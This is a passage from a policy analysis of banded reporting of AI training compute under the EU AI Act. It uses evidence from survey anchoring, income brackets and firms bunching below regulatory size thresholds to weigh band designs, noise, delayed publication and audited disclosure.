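These medians come from people whom interviewers asked only in brackets. Another national survey, which adds up households' spending item by item, gave a median of $1,224 for the same age group. The brackets could therefore make older Americans look either poorer or better off than they were, depending on the first figure interviewers asked about.

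Savings showed a similar pattern. The estimated median was about $12,000 when the first figure was $5,000 or less, and between $19,000 and $25,000 when it was higher. A first figure of $200,000 had less effect than one of $50,000, perhaps because people didn't take it seriously.

Hurd and colleagues open their chapter with a quotation from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman: "Collecting bracket responses without varying the anchors is criminally negligent." They recommend varying the first figure, or anchor, in every survey that uses unfolding brackets, so that analysts can measure the bias and correct for it.

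Anchoring depends on how unsure people are. In a later HRS experiment, Hurd compared two groups answering bracket questions about the value of their home. One group had given an exact value earlier in the interview, and the first figure in the bracket questions had no consistent effect on their answers. The other group were their spouses, who had not been asked before. Raising the first figure from $100,000 to $150,000 raised the spouses' estimated median home value from about $92,000 to $100,000.

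A developer filling in the EU form is much like the first group, because it has calculated its training compute and only has to find the right band. The form's example of 10^24 FLOP should therefore hardly affect its answer.

Hurd and colleagues point out that even someone with perfect records may struggle with a question like "How much did you save last year?", because it isn't clear whether to include things like a rise in the value of a home. Developers face the same difficulty when they add up training compute and have to decide how to count synthetic data and merged models.

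Developers also have different incentives from survey respondents. Most economic surveys attach no consequences to an answer, and Hurd and colleagues cite some evidence that people are usually truthful when they have nothing to gain by misreporting. A developer close to a legal threshold has a reason to misreport, so the honesty of survey respondents is weak evidence of how honestly it will report.

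### Rounding before banding

People also favour round numbers. When the AHEAD interviewers asked for exact monthly spending, the answers clustered at $500, $1,000, $1,500 and $2,000, although real spending doesn't. Hurd and colleagues found that round answers were more common among people with cognitive impairments, and that people who rounded one answer were more likely to round others.

Rounding can put someone in the wrong bracket because survey designers tend to set bracket boundaries at round numbers. A person who spends $1,040 a month but thinks of it as $1,000 will say that it isn't more than $1,000 and end up one bracket too low. Some HRS and AHEAD questions let people answer that the amount was "about equal" to the figure offered, and 5 to 10 per cent did.

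Rounding also distorts changes over time. Someone whose spending rises steadily from $1,000 may keep reporting $1,000 for years and then suddenly report $1,500.

Most compute thresholds are round numbers (powers of ten), so rounding a figure before choosing a band can move it up to a threshold. For example, a developer that rounds 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to one significant figure gets 10^25 and picks the band above the threshold. Developers can avoid this by choosing the band from the unrounded figure, but a survey respondent may not have one.

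### Recovering incomes from brackets

The US Census Bureau publishes household incomes for every county in 16 brackets, the highest being $200,000 or more. It also publishes some statistics calculated from the exact incomes, including each county's average income and Gini coefficient. The Gini measures inequality on a scale from 0, when every household has the same income, to 1, when one household has all the income. Researchers can therefore estimate these statistics from the brackets and check their estimates against the published figures.

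*Robust estimation of inequality from binned incomes* (von Hippel, Scarpino and Holas, 2014) tested two common methods of estimating inequality from bracketed incomes, using data for all 3,221 counties. One method places every household at the midpoint of its bracket, with a special rule for the top bracket. The other fits up to ten standard curves and uses the best-fitting one or a weighted average of them.

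Both methods estimated averages well. With the midpoint method, the average error in county mean income was between 0 and 1 per cent, and the squared correlation between estimated and true means was 0.98 to 0.99. Estimates of medians were nearly as good. Some measures of inequality were harder to estimate. An earlier draft of the study, *Estimating inequality from binned incomes* (2014), reports that estimates of the Theil index and the mean log deviation were 6 to 25 per cent too low for US states.

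Merging the 16 brackets into eight made estimates from both midpoints and fitted curves only somewhat worse. With four brackets, both methods were inaccurate, although fitted curves did better.

A third method, from *Better Estimates from Binned Income Data* (von Hippel, Hunter and Drown, 2017), takes the share of households below each bracket edge, which the data give exactly, and joins these points with straight lines or smooth curves. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in the Gini, first for estimates from the brackets alone and then for estimates that also use each county's true average income.

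| Method | Brackets alone | With the true average |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoints | 4% | 2% |
| Standard curves | 4% | Not tested |
| Joined points, straight lines | 3% | 1% |
| Joined points, smooth curves | 3% | 1% |

Knowing the average helped far more than choosing a better method. Jargowsky and Wheeler's *Estimating Income Statistics from Grouped Data* (2018) also uses the known average to constrain how incomes are distributed over the brackets. *Tuning Parameter-Free Nonparametric Density Estimation from Tabulated Summary Data* (2022) takes another approach, maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that requires the fewest assumptions beyond the data in the table.

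### Why the average helps so much

The average mainly helps with the top bracket. In Nantucket, Massachusetts, the richest county in the data, about 14 per cent of households had incomes of $200,000 or more, but the brackets don't show how much more.

The traditional solution is to assume that incomes in the top two brackets follow the Pareto distribution described earlier, and to estimate its exponent α from the two counts:

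α = ln[(n₁ + n₂) / n₂] / ln(L₂ / L₁)

Here n₂ is the number of households in the top bracket, n₁ is the number in the bracket below, and L₂ and L₁ are the lower limits of the two brackets. Nantucket had 521 households in the top bracket and 200 in the $150,000 to $200,000 bracket, so α is about 1.13. The average income in the top bracket would then be $200,000 × α/(α − 1), or about $1.75 million.

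That is much too high. The county's true average income was $137,811, which makes its total income about $499 million. Placing the households below $200,000 at the midpoints of their brackets accounts for $244 million. The remaining $255 million comes to about $490,000 for each of the 521 households above $200,000. The Pareto assumption overstates that average by a factor of more than three and would put the county's average at about $318,000.

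The formula is so unstable because α is close to 1, where the average becomes infinite. Von Hippel and colleagues found infinite estimates for some counties with few households. They proposed using the harmonic mean, L₂ × (1 + 1/α), which grows much more slowly as α falls. For Nantucket it gives about $377,000, which is too low but much closer to the true average.

They also recommended treating any α below 1 as 1, so that the estimate for the top bracket is never more than twice its lower limit. This rule suits American incomes but could be badly wrong for training compute. In the earlier example of 40 models, a top band of "10^26 or more" would get an estimate of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the three models in it were spread evenly on a log scale up to 10^27, their average would be about 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly twice the estimate.

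A known average would also help here. If an authority knew the average compute of all 40 models, and assumed an even spread on a log scale within each of the lower bands, it could subtract the estimated compute of those bands from the total. This would give the combined compute of the top three models to within about 7 per cent (one standard deviation), but the authority still wouldn't know how that compute was divided among the three.

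Fitted curves also have problems when there are few records. The most flexible standard curve gave no usable estimate in 4 per cent of counties. Statistical tests rejected even the best-fitting curves in at least three-quarters of counties, although the estimates were often good. With only 40 models, such a test would rarely reject any plausible curve, so passing it would be little evidence that the curve was right.

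### Fixed brackets and rising values

If bracket limits stay the same while incomes rise, more households end up in the top bracket. If high incomes follow a Pareto distribution with shape parameter α, doubling every income multiplies the share of households above a fixed limit by 2^α. Von Hippel and colleagues found that α was above 2 in nearly every state, so doubling incomes would at least quadruple the share in the top bracket in those states. Incomes growing at 4 per cent a year double in about 18 years.

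Training compute for leading models has historically doubled in less than six months. Suppose compute for all 40 models in the example, not just the leading ones, grew 4.5-fold a year, and the top band stayed at "10^26 or more". Under the normal curve fitted earlier, the share of models in that band would rise from about 7 per cent to 20 per cent after one year, 42 per cent after two and 68 per cent after three. With more than half the models in a band that has no upper limit, the reports would no longer give an upper limit even for the median. Only the parameter bands on the EU form have this weakness.

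The obvious remedy is to raise the limits, as the HRS did between its first two rounds (1992 and 1994) so that fewer people would fall in the open-ended brackets. For some assets it also changed the first figure that interviewers offered, and Hurd compared the results with the answers of people who gave exact values.

| Asset | First figure, 1992 and 1994 | Change in median, exact answers | Change in median, bracketed answers |
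|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | $25,000, unchanged | +44% | +25% |
| Checking and savings accounts | $5,000, then $50,000 | None | +100% |
| Certificates of deposit and Treasury bills | $5,000, then $25,000 | None | +100% |
| Bonds | $25,000, then $10,000 | +67% | None |

Raising the first figure seems to have created false growth, and lowering it seems to have hidden some that was real. Even leaving it unchanged hid part of the rise in the value of shares. Some other assets didn't fit the pattern, and the comparison assumes that the same kind of people needed brackets in both rounds.

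Without anchoring, small errors can also hide real trends. Inequality in US family incomes, measured by the Gini coefficient, rose by about 5 per cent between 1970 and 1980. The midpoint method showed a fall because its errors, though never more than 10 per cent, varied between censuses.

A regulator could change its bands with less risk to comparability than survey researchers can, because developers that keep exact records could re-sort their old figures into the new bands. Survey researchers can't re-sort answers from people who never gave an exact figure.

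### Counting households and classifying them

The county estimates are accurate partly because errors for individual households cancel out. Nantucket had 358 households with incomes between $60,000 and $75,000. The midpoint method assigns each an income of $67,500, which is wrong for nearly all of them but makes little difference to the county's average.

The bracket would not be enough, however, to apply a legal limit of $70,000 to individual households. If incomes were spread evenly within the bracket, about 119 of these households would be above the limit. That could be a good estimate, but it wouldn't show which households they were, and the midpoint method would put all 358 below the limit.

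An AI regulator has to decide which duties apply to each model, and an accurate count won't help with that if the threshold falls inside a band.

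## Can banded data reveal developers who stop just below a threshold?

A legal threshold can change the values that developers report. If duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, a developer that planned to use slightly more compute may use slightly less, or may report the lower of two defensible estimates. If many developers do this, there will be more models than expected just below the threshold and fewer just above it. Economists call this pattern bunching and use it to measure how strongly people and firms respond to a rule.

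### How to measure bunching

An analyst first has to estimate how many cases would be near the threshold without the rule. The usual method is to set aside the cases close to the threshold, fit a smooth curve to the rest, and extend the curve across the gap. The excess is the actual number of cases just below the threshold minus the number the curve predicts.

In a hypothetical set of 200 models, each was trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. Away from the threshold, each interval of 0.1 log10 units contains about ten models, so the fitted curve is flat on a log scale.

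| Training compute (FLOP) | Width in log10 units | Models | Predicted by the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 to 7.9 × 10^24 | 0.9 | 90 | 90 |
| 7.9 × 10^24 to 10^25 | 0.1 | 17 | 10 |
| 10^25 to 1.26 × 10^25 | 0.1 | 3 | 10 |
| 1.26 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 0.9 | 90 | 90 |

Exact figures make clustering just below a threshold easy to detect. If each of the 20 models nearest the threshold were equally likely to be on either side, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 3 would happen about once in 400 times.

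Now suppose the developers report only a power of ten. If they round down, 107 models are reported as 10^24 and 93 as 10^25. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. If they round to the nearest power on a log scale, the models reported as 10^25 fall on both sides of the threshold. The excess below it and the shortage above it cancel out, leaving exactly the 100 models that the curve predicts.

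If bands are aligned with the threshold, bunching can therefore still show up in the ratio between the number of models in the band just below it and the number in the band just above. A band that spans the threshold hides bunching completely. Even with aligned bands, small amounts of bunching are hard to detect, because about 14 of the 100 models expected above the threshold would have to end up below it before the change in the ratio became statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

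Even a significant ratio shows avoidance only if the analyst knows what the ratio would have been without the rule. The counts of 107 and 93 would also fit a smooth distribution in which each tenfold band has 13 per cent fewer models than the one below. The normal curve fitted earlier to 40 hypothetical models assumes no avoidance, yet it predicts a much more uneven split, with about 15 models in the 10^24 band and 10 in the 10^25 band.

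Comparing the ratio before and after the rule took effect is less convincing because training compute has grown so fast that the distribution would have changed anyway. An analyst could also check the ratio around 10^24 FLOP, where none of the main legal duties begins. If there were an excess below that number too, it would suggest that developers favour round numbers or that the curve is wrong.

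### How firms respond to size thresholds

French firms take on many extra obligations when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council and a profit-sharing plan. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2012, revised 2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen used tax records that included about 200,000 manufacturing firms. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but they found unusually many firms with between about 46 and 49 employees and a sharp drop at 50. There were also fewer firms at all larger sizes than the pattern among small firms would predict. From this, the researchers estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

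Many of those firms may have kept growing but declared fewer employees than they had. The tax records contain the headcount that each employer declared. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated headcounts from payroll records, which employers can't easily manipulate, in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported rose from about 50 to 70 per cent at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees became more likely to understate their headcount by one, firms with 51 by two, and so on, which is hard to explain as carelessness.

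The false figures seem to have helped firms avoid obligations, since the share with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent when the declared headcount passed 49. Garicano and colleagues also tried payroll data and found a less distinct jump but similar cost estimates, which depend mainly on the shortage of firms at all sizes above 50. The dispute matters for AI because a cluster of reported figures below a compute threshold could likewise mean that developers trained smaller models or merely reported lower figures.

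For American banks, the clearest evidence is at $10 billion in assets, where the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced stress tests, a cap on debit-card fees and a new regulator. Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's blog, looked at quarterly figures for banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets. Of those banks, the share below $10 billion rose from 48 per cent before the Act to 77 per cent after it. Slightly smaller and larger banks showed no such shift.

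*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) compared the number of banks within $1 billion above the $10 billion threshold with the number within $1 billion below it. The ratio fell from 1.09 to 0.42. The paper found no similar excess of banks just below $20 billion or $40 billion, which are round numbers without legal consequences. It estimated that the rules beginning at $10 billion cost banks about 0.41 per cent of annual profits, and that this cost fell by about half after Congress relaxed some of the rules in 2018.

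The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) found that bunching at $50 billion weakened after regulators removed that threshold, and that bunching appeared below the new one at $100 billion. This shift is stronger evidence than a single cluster, because few other explanations would account for bunching that moves with the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to plan for updating AI thresholds as the technology changes. Each update would let researchers run a similar test.

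American public companies have similar limits on their public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found bunching below limits of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. Share prices move, so a company can't land exactly on a limit, and the excess is spread out rather than concentrated in a spike. The researchers therefore used the cumulative distribution, the share of companies at or below each size, and compared it with years when the limit didn't apply. Bunching makes this curve bulge around the limit. The largest reduction that a company was willing to make is roughly

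Δ = √(2A / f)

where A is the area of the bulge and f is the density of companies at the limit without the rule. The formula treats the bulge as a triangle with base Δ and height f × Δ. Banded data give the height of the cumulative curve only at the band edges, so they don't give A.

The size of the response is less certain. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* found fairly modest bunching at $75 million, concentrated in 2003 to 2009 and almost absent afterwards. According to the paper, the amount of bunching doesn't by itself measure the cost of a rule, because it also depends on the cost of staying below the limit. If staying below costs little, even a mild rule can produce a large cluster.

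### How fine the data had to be

All these researchers needed exact or nearly exact sizes, and had them. The table shows where the French bulge began. For the other thresholds, it shows the estimated size of the "marginal" firm, which would have been equally well off above or below the threshold.

| Threshold | Data | Bulge or marginal firm | Distance in log10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 employees | Declared headcount, averaged over four quarters | Bulge from 46 | 0.04 |
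| $10 billion in bank assets | Quarter-end assets | About $11 billion | 0.04 |
| $25 million float | Float in annual reports | $27 million | 0.03 |
| $75 million float | Float in annual reports | $95 million | 0.10 |
| $700 million float | Float in annual reports | $838 million | 0.08 |

The largest of these distances is a tenth of a decade band. Garicano and colleagues also simulated errors in the headcount. The bulge was visible when the typical error was a factor of about 1.16, but almost impossible to see when it was about 1.65. Placing every value at the middle of a decade band creates a typical error of a factor of 1.9.

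If AI developers responded as banks did, the threshold would affect only models that would otherwise have exceeded it by up to about 10 per cent. On the older trend of 4.5-fold growth a year, a developer's compute rises by that much in about three weeks, so a developer that keeps growing would probably cross the threshold with its next model anyway. AI developers might give up more than that to avoid the duties, though, since nobody has measured how much compute they would sacrifice.

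### Comparing models on either side

A regulator may also want to know whether the duties above a threshold achieve anything. Regression discontinuity, a standard method for testing this, compares cases just above the threshold with cases just below it. Because these cases are all nearly the same size, a sudden difference between the two groups is probably due to the rule.

Bands make the two groups much less alike. Suppose that a score for the amount of safety testing rises by 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and that the duties above 10^25 FLOP add another 5. With exact figures and enough models, the measured jump at the threshold is 5 points. With bands, the average for the 10^25 decade is 25 points higher than for the 10^24 decade, and 20 of those points come from the increase in compute.

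An analyst could try to remove the trend by fitting a line to the bands on each side of the threshold and extending both lines to it. The economist Yingying Dong showed in 2015 that rounding can bias this estimate even when the analyst chooses the right kind of curve. Suppose that, in the example, testing rises by 20 points per tenfold increase in compute below the threshold and by 30 above it. Compute rounded down to a power of ten is on average half a log10 unit too low. This raises the lower line by 10 points and the upper line by 15, so the estimated effect is 10 points instead of 5.

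Dong's correction uses the average rounding error in the bands to subtract the extra 5 points. The correction is easy if values are spread evenly within each band. Bunching makes the spread uneven, because it moves models to the top of the band below the threshold and leaves a gap at the bottom of the band above.

Michal Kolesár and Christoph Rothe also pointed out in 2018 that when data contain only a few distinct values, a common way of calculating the margin of error can make it far too small, because it doesn't allow properly for a trend that bends between those values. They recommended that analysts state how sharply the trend could bend and widen the margin to match. If the slope in the example can change by up to 10 points for each log10 unit of compute, straight lines through two bands on each side, each one unit wide, could miss the true effect by up to 6.7 points, more than the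 effect itself. With bands a tenth of a unit wide, the largest error would be 0.07 points.

Comparing models on either side of a threshold is unreliable, even with exact figures, if developers choose which side to be on. Alvero and colleagues compared spending by banks on either side of $10 billion and found almost no difference in most of the expenses that regulation should increase. They argued that such comparisons probably understate the cost of regulation, partly because banks can avoid the rules by staying small. Models just below a compute threshold could be similarly unrepresentative if their developers are those most eager to avoid the duties.

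### Too few models for a good test

The AI Office has compute to two significant figures, which is precise enough to look for bunching, but it has few models to analyse. In Kumar and Manning's count for April 2025, about 28 publicly available models were between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If models are equally dense on both sides of the 10^25 threshold, about six would be within a tenth of a log10 unit of it. All six would have to be below the threshold for the result to be statistically significant. The Cleveland Fed found six banks near its $700 billion threshold and considered that too few to analyse.

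Exact data could become more useful as the number of models grows. The median forecasts for the end of 2028 imply 84 models in that tenfold range of compute, so about 17 near the threshold. A split of 13 below and 4 above would then be statistically significant. To produce that split, about half of the models that belonged just above the threshold would have to end up below it. Bank researchers can also observe the same bank every quarter, whereas a model usually has one training total.

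A significant result would still be hard to interpret. The 30 per cent margin of error alone could put any model within a tenth of a unit of the threshold on either side of it. A cluster of reports at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP might come from developers that trained smaller models or that estimated low within the permitted margin. In France, payroll records could separate the two explanations. For AI, a second estimate by the other standard formula would not reliably do so, because the two formulas differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is more than the gap between these reports and the threshold.

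There is no public evidence that a developer has kept a model below a compute threshold to avoid regulation, and there seems to be no published bunching study of training compute. EngGPT2's developers checked its status under the AI Act, but that doesn't show they aimed to stay below a threshold. Apertus was at about 84 per cent of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold after its extra pre-training, but a run can also stop there because the data or computer time has run out. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used under 10^26 FLOP doesn't show how close they were to that number.

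The AI Office would therefore learn more by examining individual models than by testing for a pattern. For a model reported slightly below the threshold, it can ask for the calculation, the assumptions behind it and the estimate made before training. It can then check whether the developer left out compute that should count, or changed its method when the total came close to the threshold. A national authority that has only a decade band couldn't tell which models to examine.

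Such a review may find that the developer did nothing wrong, because a developer that actually used 9 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold, whatever its motive. Liberty Street Economics made a similar point about banks: if size itself creates risk, a rule that discourages growth may be working partly as intended. That argument is weaker for AI, where capability can grow without more compute.

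## How could bands be designed to keep what regulators need?

The bands on the EU form hide some things that a regulator would want to know, such as which models are just below a threshold. Publishing exact figures would solve this, but developers have reasons to keep those figures secret. Better bands would reveal more to regulators without revealing much to competitors.

### What the bands protect

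An exact compute figure helps a competitor work out a developer's training recipe, including the model's size and the amount of training data. Suppose a competitor estimates from a model's speed and price that it has 200 to 300 billion active parameters. If the developer reports 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the competitor can divide that by six times the parameter count to estimate 23 to 35 trillion training tokens. If the developer reports only a band from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the estimate widens to about 6 to 83 trillion.

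A competitor still learns something from the band. If the standard deviation of its best guess of a model's compute is a factor of two, the band reduces that uncertainty to a factor of about 1.7 when the guess is in the middle of the band, and to about 1.5 when it is right on the lower edge. Reporting compute to two significant figures would reduce it to about 1.2, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty would be the developer's own measurement error.

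Security is a separate concern. A compute total is of little use to a thief, but the calculation behind it can include the chips used, the length of the run and the stages of training. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, which the *Model Documentation Form* cites, authorities must protect the trade secrets they obtain, keep the data secure and delete it when they no longer need it. This weakens the case for giving national authorities only bands, since the law already forbids them to pass on an exact figure. But the law can't rule out leaks, and authorities in all 27 EU member states could each hold a copy.

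Anthropic made the developers' case for confidentiality in the autumn of 2026, when it let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. The company could redact anything that wasn't public, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the data METR saw included training compute in each domain. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a competitor could copy a successful split of compute between domains. But the same reason would justify withholding almost any figure that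 explains why a model is good.

The same investigation also produced a good argument for publishing more. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

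"Less than two" is a band with an edge at two, so it doesn't distinguish a factor of 1.1 from one just under two. The difference mattered here because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

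Some information that developers might want to protect is already public. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's stock-market filing attributed less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year to serving customers. A competitor can learn the size of Anthropic's research budget from these figures, but not how much compute went into a particular model, which a compute band can still keep secret.

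### Six models under five schemes

Suppose two developers, A and B, each release three models at one-year intervals. A's training compute grows by a factor of about 4.5 each year, and B's doubles. The regulator cares about the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold and could use any of five reporting schemes.

| Model | Exact figure (FLOP) | Nearest power | Aligned decade band | Aligned, finer near 10^25 | Crossing flag |
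|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 1–5 × 10^24 | No |
| A2 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 5–10 × 10^24 | No |
| A3 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 2–10 × 10^25 | Yes |
| B1 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 5–10 × 10^24 | No |
| B2 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1–2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| B3 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 2–10 × 10^25 | Yes |

Models A2 and B1 are below the threshold but approaching it, since both used more than half the threshold amount of compute. The next table shows what a regulator could work out from each scheme, with growth averaged over the two years.

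| Scheme | Models it places above or below 10^25 | Approaches it shows | A's yearly growth | B's yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figures | 6 of 6 | A2 and B1 | 4.5 times | 2.0 times |
| Nearest power | 2 of 6 | Neither | 3.2 to 32 times | 0.3 to 3.2 times |
| Aligned decade bands | 6 of 6 | Neither | 1 to 10 times | 1 to 10 times |
| Aligned, finer near 10^25 | 6 of 6 | A2 and B1 | 2 to 10 times | 1.4 to 4.5 times |
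| Crossing flag alone | 6 of 6 | Neither | Above 1, no upper limit | Above 1, no upper limit |

The growth ranges come from comparing each developer's first and last models. With the finer bands, for example, A1 used at most 5 × 10^24 FLOP and A3 used at least 2 × 10^25, so developer A's training compute grew at least fourfold in two years, or at least twofold a year.

A yes-or-no flag is all that a regulator needs to apply the legal duties, and it tells competitors the least. It is also the hardest to question, because it doesn't show which models are close to the threshold. Given the Commission's 30 per cent margin of error, A2 and B2 could each actually be on the other side. The finer bands put both models in the narrow bands next to the threshold, which shows that they need a closer check.

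Rounding to the nearest power shows that A grew faster than B, while aligned decade bands don't, but only because A's three models happened to fall into three different bands. With other starting points, the aligned bands would have done better.

### Rules for the bands

The bands should have an edge on every threshold in use. Bands with edges at each power of ten are enough for the main thresholds of 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Adding an edge at a third of each power of ten would also cover the EU's two fallback limits for modified models.

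These extra edges would also split each decade into two nearly equal bands, of 0.52 and 0.48 log10 units. A2 and B1 would both be in the band from 3.3 × 10^24 to 10^25, so the regulator would have its early warning. A's growth would be between 3.2 and 10 times a year and B's between 1 and 3.2, so the regulator could tell that A grew faster. For these six models, half-decade bands are therefore better than the finer scheme in the table for measuring growth, though their warning comes earlier and is less specific. They would also keep less secret. The competitor whose guess was uncertain by a factor of two could narrow that to a factor of about 1.4, instead of 1.7, if the guess was in the middle of the band.

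Bands of equal width on a log scale make a doubling equally easy to notice at any size. The form's parameter bands are uneven, so they don't do this. Equal bands could each span about a factor of three, running from 1 to 3 billion parameters, 3 to 10 billion, and so on. A regulator interested in only one threshold doesn't need the same detail at every size, and would do better with narrow bands around that threshold, as long as the threshold didn't move.

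The form also needs a rounding rule, because "order of magnitude" can be read in two ways. A single sentence could tell developers to choose the band that contains their unrounded figure. This would take little work, though developers that used the other reading would have to correct their entries. A sharp boundary between bands suggests more accuracy than the estimates have, since 9.9 × 10^24 and 1.01 × 10^25 are effectively the same measurement. Developers could therefore tick a box if their figure is within 30 per cent of a legal threshold. Only regulators should see that box, because it would reveal the figure quite precisely.

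Developers should calculate cumulative compute before they choose a band, since two training stages that are each below a threshold can together exceed it. But a company that modifies somebody else's model may not know how much compute the original developer used. The original developer could send that figure to the AI Office, which would add the modifying company's compute and tell that company only which band the total is in. Developers of small models would also have to track compute that they can now ignore, such as compute used to generate synthetic data.

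Regulators should divide the open-ended top band before the largest models reach it. For parameter counts, they could replace "more than 1 trillion" with bands from 1 to 3 trillion, 3 to 10 trillion and 10 to 30 trillion. If they added a band only when a developer needed one, announcing it would reveal that somebody had built a model of that size. Adding bands on a fixed schedule avoids this. Even so, a band that contains only one model hides little about that model if competitors know which one it is.

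Finally, somebody has to keep the exact records so that old reports can be re-sorted if the bands change. If the EU raised its threshold to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, the developers could re-sort A3, B2 and B3 in minutes, even though all three have the same decade entry. The records should list each stage of training separately, because the rules on which stages count may also change.

Developers are best placed to keep the detailed records, since Article 78 requires authorities to delete data they no longer need. But a developer could alter an old figure after learning where the new threshold would be. To prevent this, it could give the regulator a cryptographic hash of the record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. The record would need to include a long random string as well as the figure. There are only 90 possible two-digit figures in each factor-of-ten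 range, so anyone who saw the hash of a figure alone could find the figure by trying them all. Detailed records kept for years could also be stolen, and no choice of bands removes that risk.

### Alternatives to giving everyone the same band

The EU already gives exact figures to one authority and bands to others. The AI Office could also use the exact figure to send national authorities a flag showing whether a model has crossed the threshold, much as American mortgage data include a flag for one legal limit. National authorities would then not have to interpret a compute band. To protect the exact figure, the EU would have to restrict every other entry that reveals compute, including training energy, which the form now gives national authorities to two significant figures.

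This arrangement depends on the AI Office alone. If the office misreads a figure or lacks the staff to check it, nobody else has the information to notice. A second reader would help. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models in 2025, so METR could compare what the public would read with what Anthropic had removed.

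Delayed publication would suit researchers more than regulators. A developer could report a band at release and the exact figure 18 months later. If the developer's training compute had grown by a factor of 4.5 each year, the published figure would be about a tenth of its current level. Researchers could still use the old figures to look for bunching and to learn how models are distributed inside the bands.

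Delay protects a developer much less if its compute stays flat for two years, because an old total is then almost as informative as a new one. The ratio of tokens to parameters may stay useful for longer than the total. Delay also doesn't help a regulator that has to decide today whether a model is above the threshold.

Another option is to multiply each figure by a random factor before publishing it. If the typical error were the same as a decade band's (a factor of 1.9), A2 would have a 44 per cent chance of appearing above 10^25 and B2 a 39 per cent chance of appearing below it. Figures altered this way therefore cannot be a basis for legal duties unless they are published with a flag showing whether the exact figure crosses the threshold.

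Noise is better for studying trends, because random errors are independent, unlike those from banding, and an analyst who knows how large they are can correct for them. The details matter a good deal:

- The authority has to draw the random factor, because a developer could keep drawing until it liked the result.
- Each model should get only one draw. If a developer published nine versions of the same total with fresh noise each time, averaging them would cut the error from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.25.

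In audited disclosure, an outsider reads the exact figures and vouches for what the developer publishes. This is the only one of these alternatives that tests whether the figure is true, and an auditor can also object that a true statement is misleading, as METR did with "less than two". An audit's usefulness depends heavily on the contract. Anthropic could redact METR's evidence, but METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material. Mowshowitz would still prefer Congress to see the full report, and supports a proposal to subpoena the company. Unlike a voluntary auditor, a regulator with legal powers doesn't need the developer's permission to look.

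### Reporting what compute is for

All these schemes describe the compute used to make a finished model. Two recent efforts instead report how a company divides its compute between activities, including research that never becomes a product.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, gives a snapshot of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of that research (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). Safety work used about 6 per cent of the company's AI research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

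A training-compute band shows none of this. Two developers could both report 10^25 FLOP for their latest models even if AI agents led a quarter of the research at one and none at the other. The first might improve its next model much faster. But Anthropic's measurements are its own estimates, and they depend on its own definitions of "leading" and "safety work". It plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor the measurements.

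Compute allocation is the easiest of the three to check. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) already provides outside estimates of compute use by five leading developers, divided into research, training and inference (running finished models).

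In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed making such reports regular and having auditors verify them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, presents them as a first step towards deliberately slowing AI development. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how they would work:

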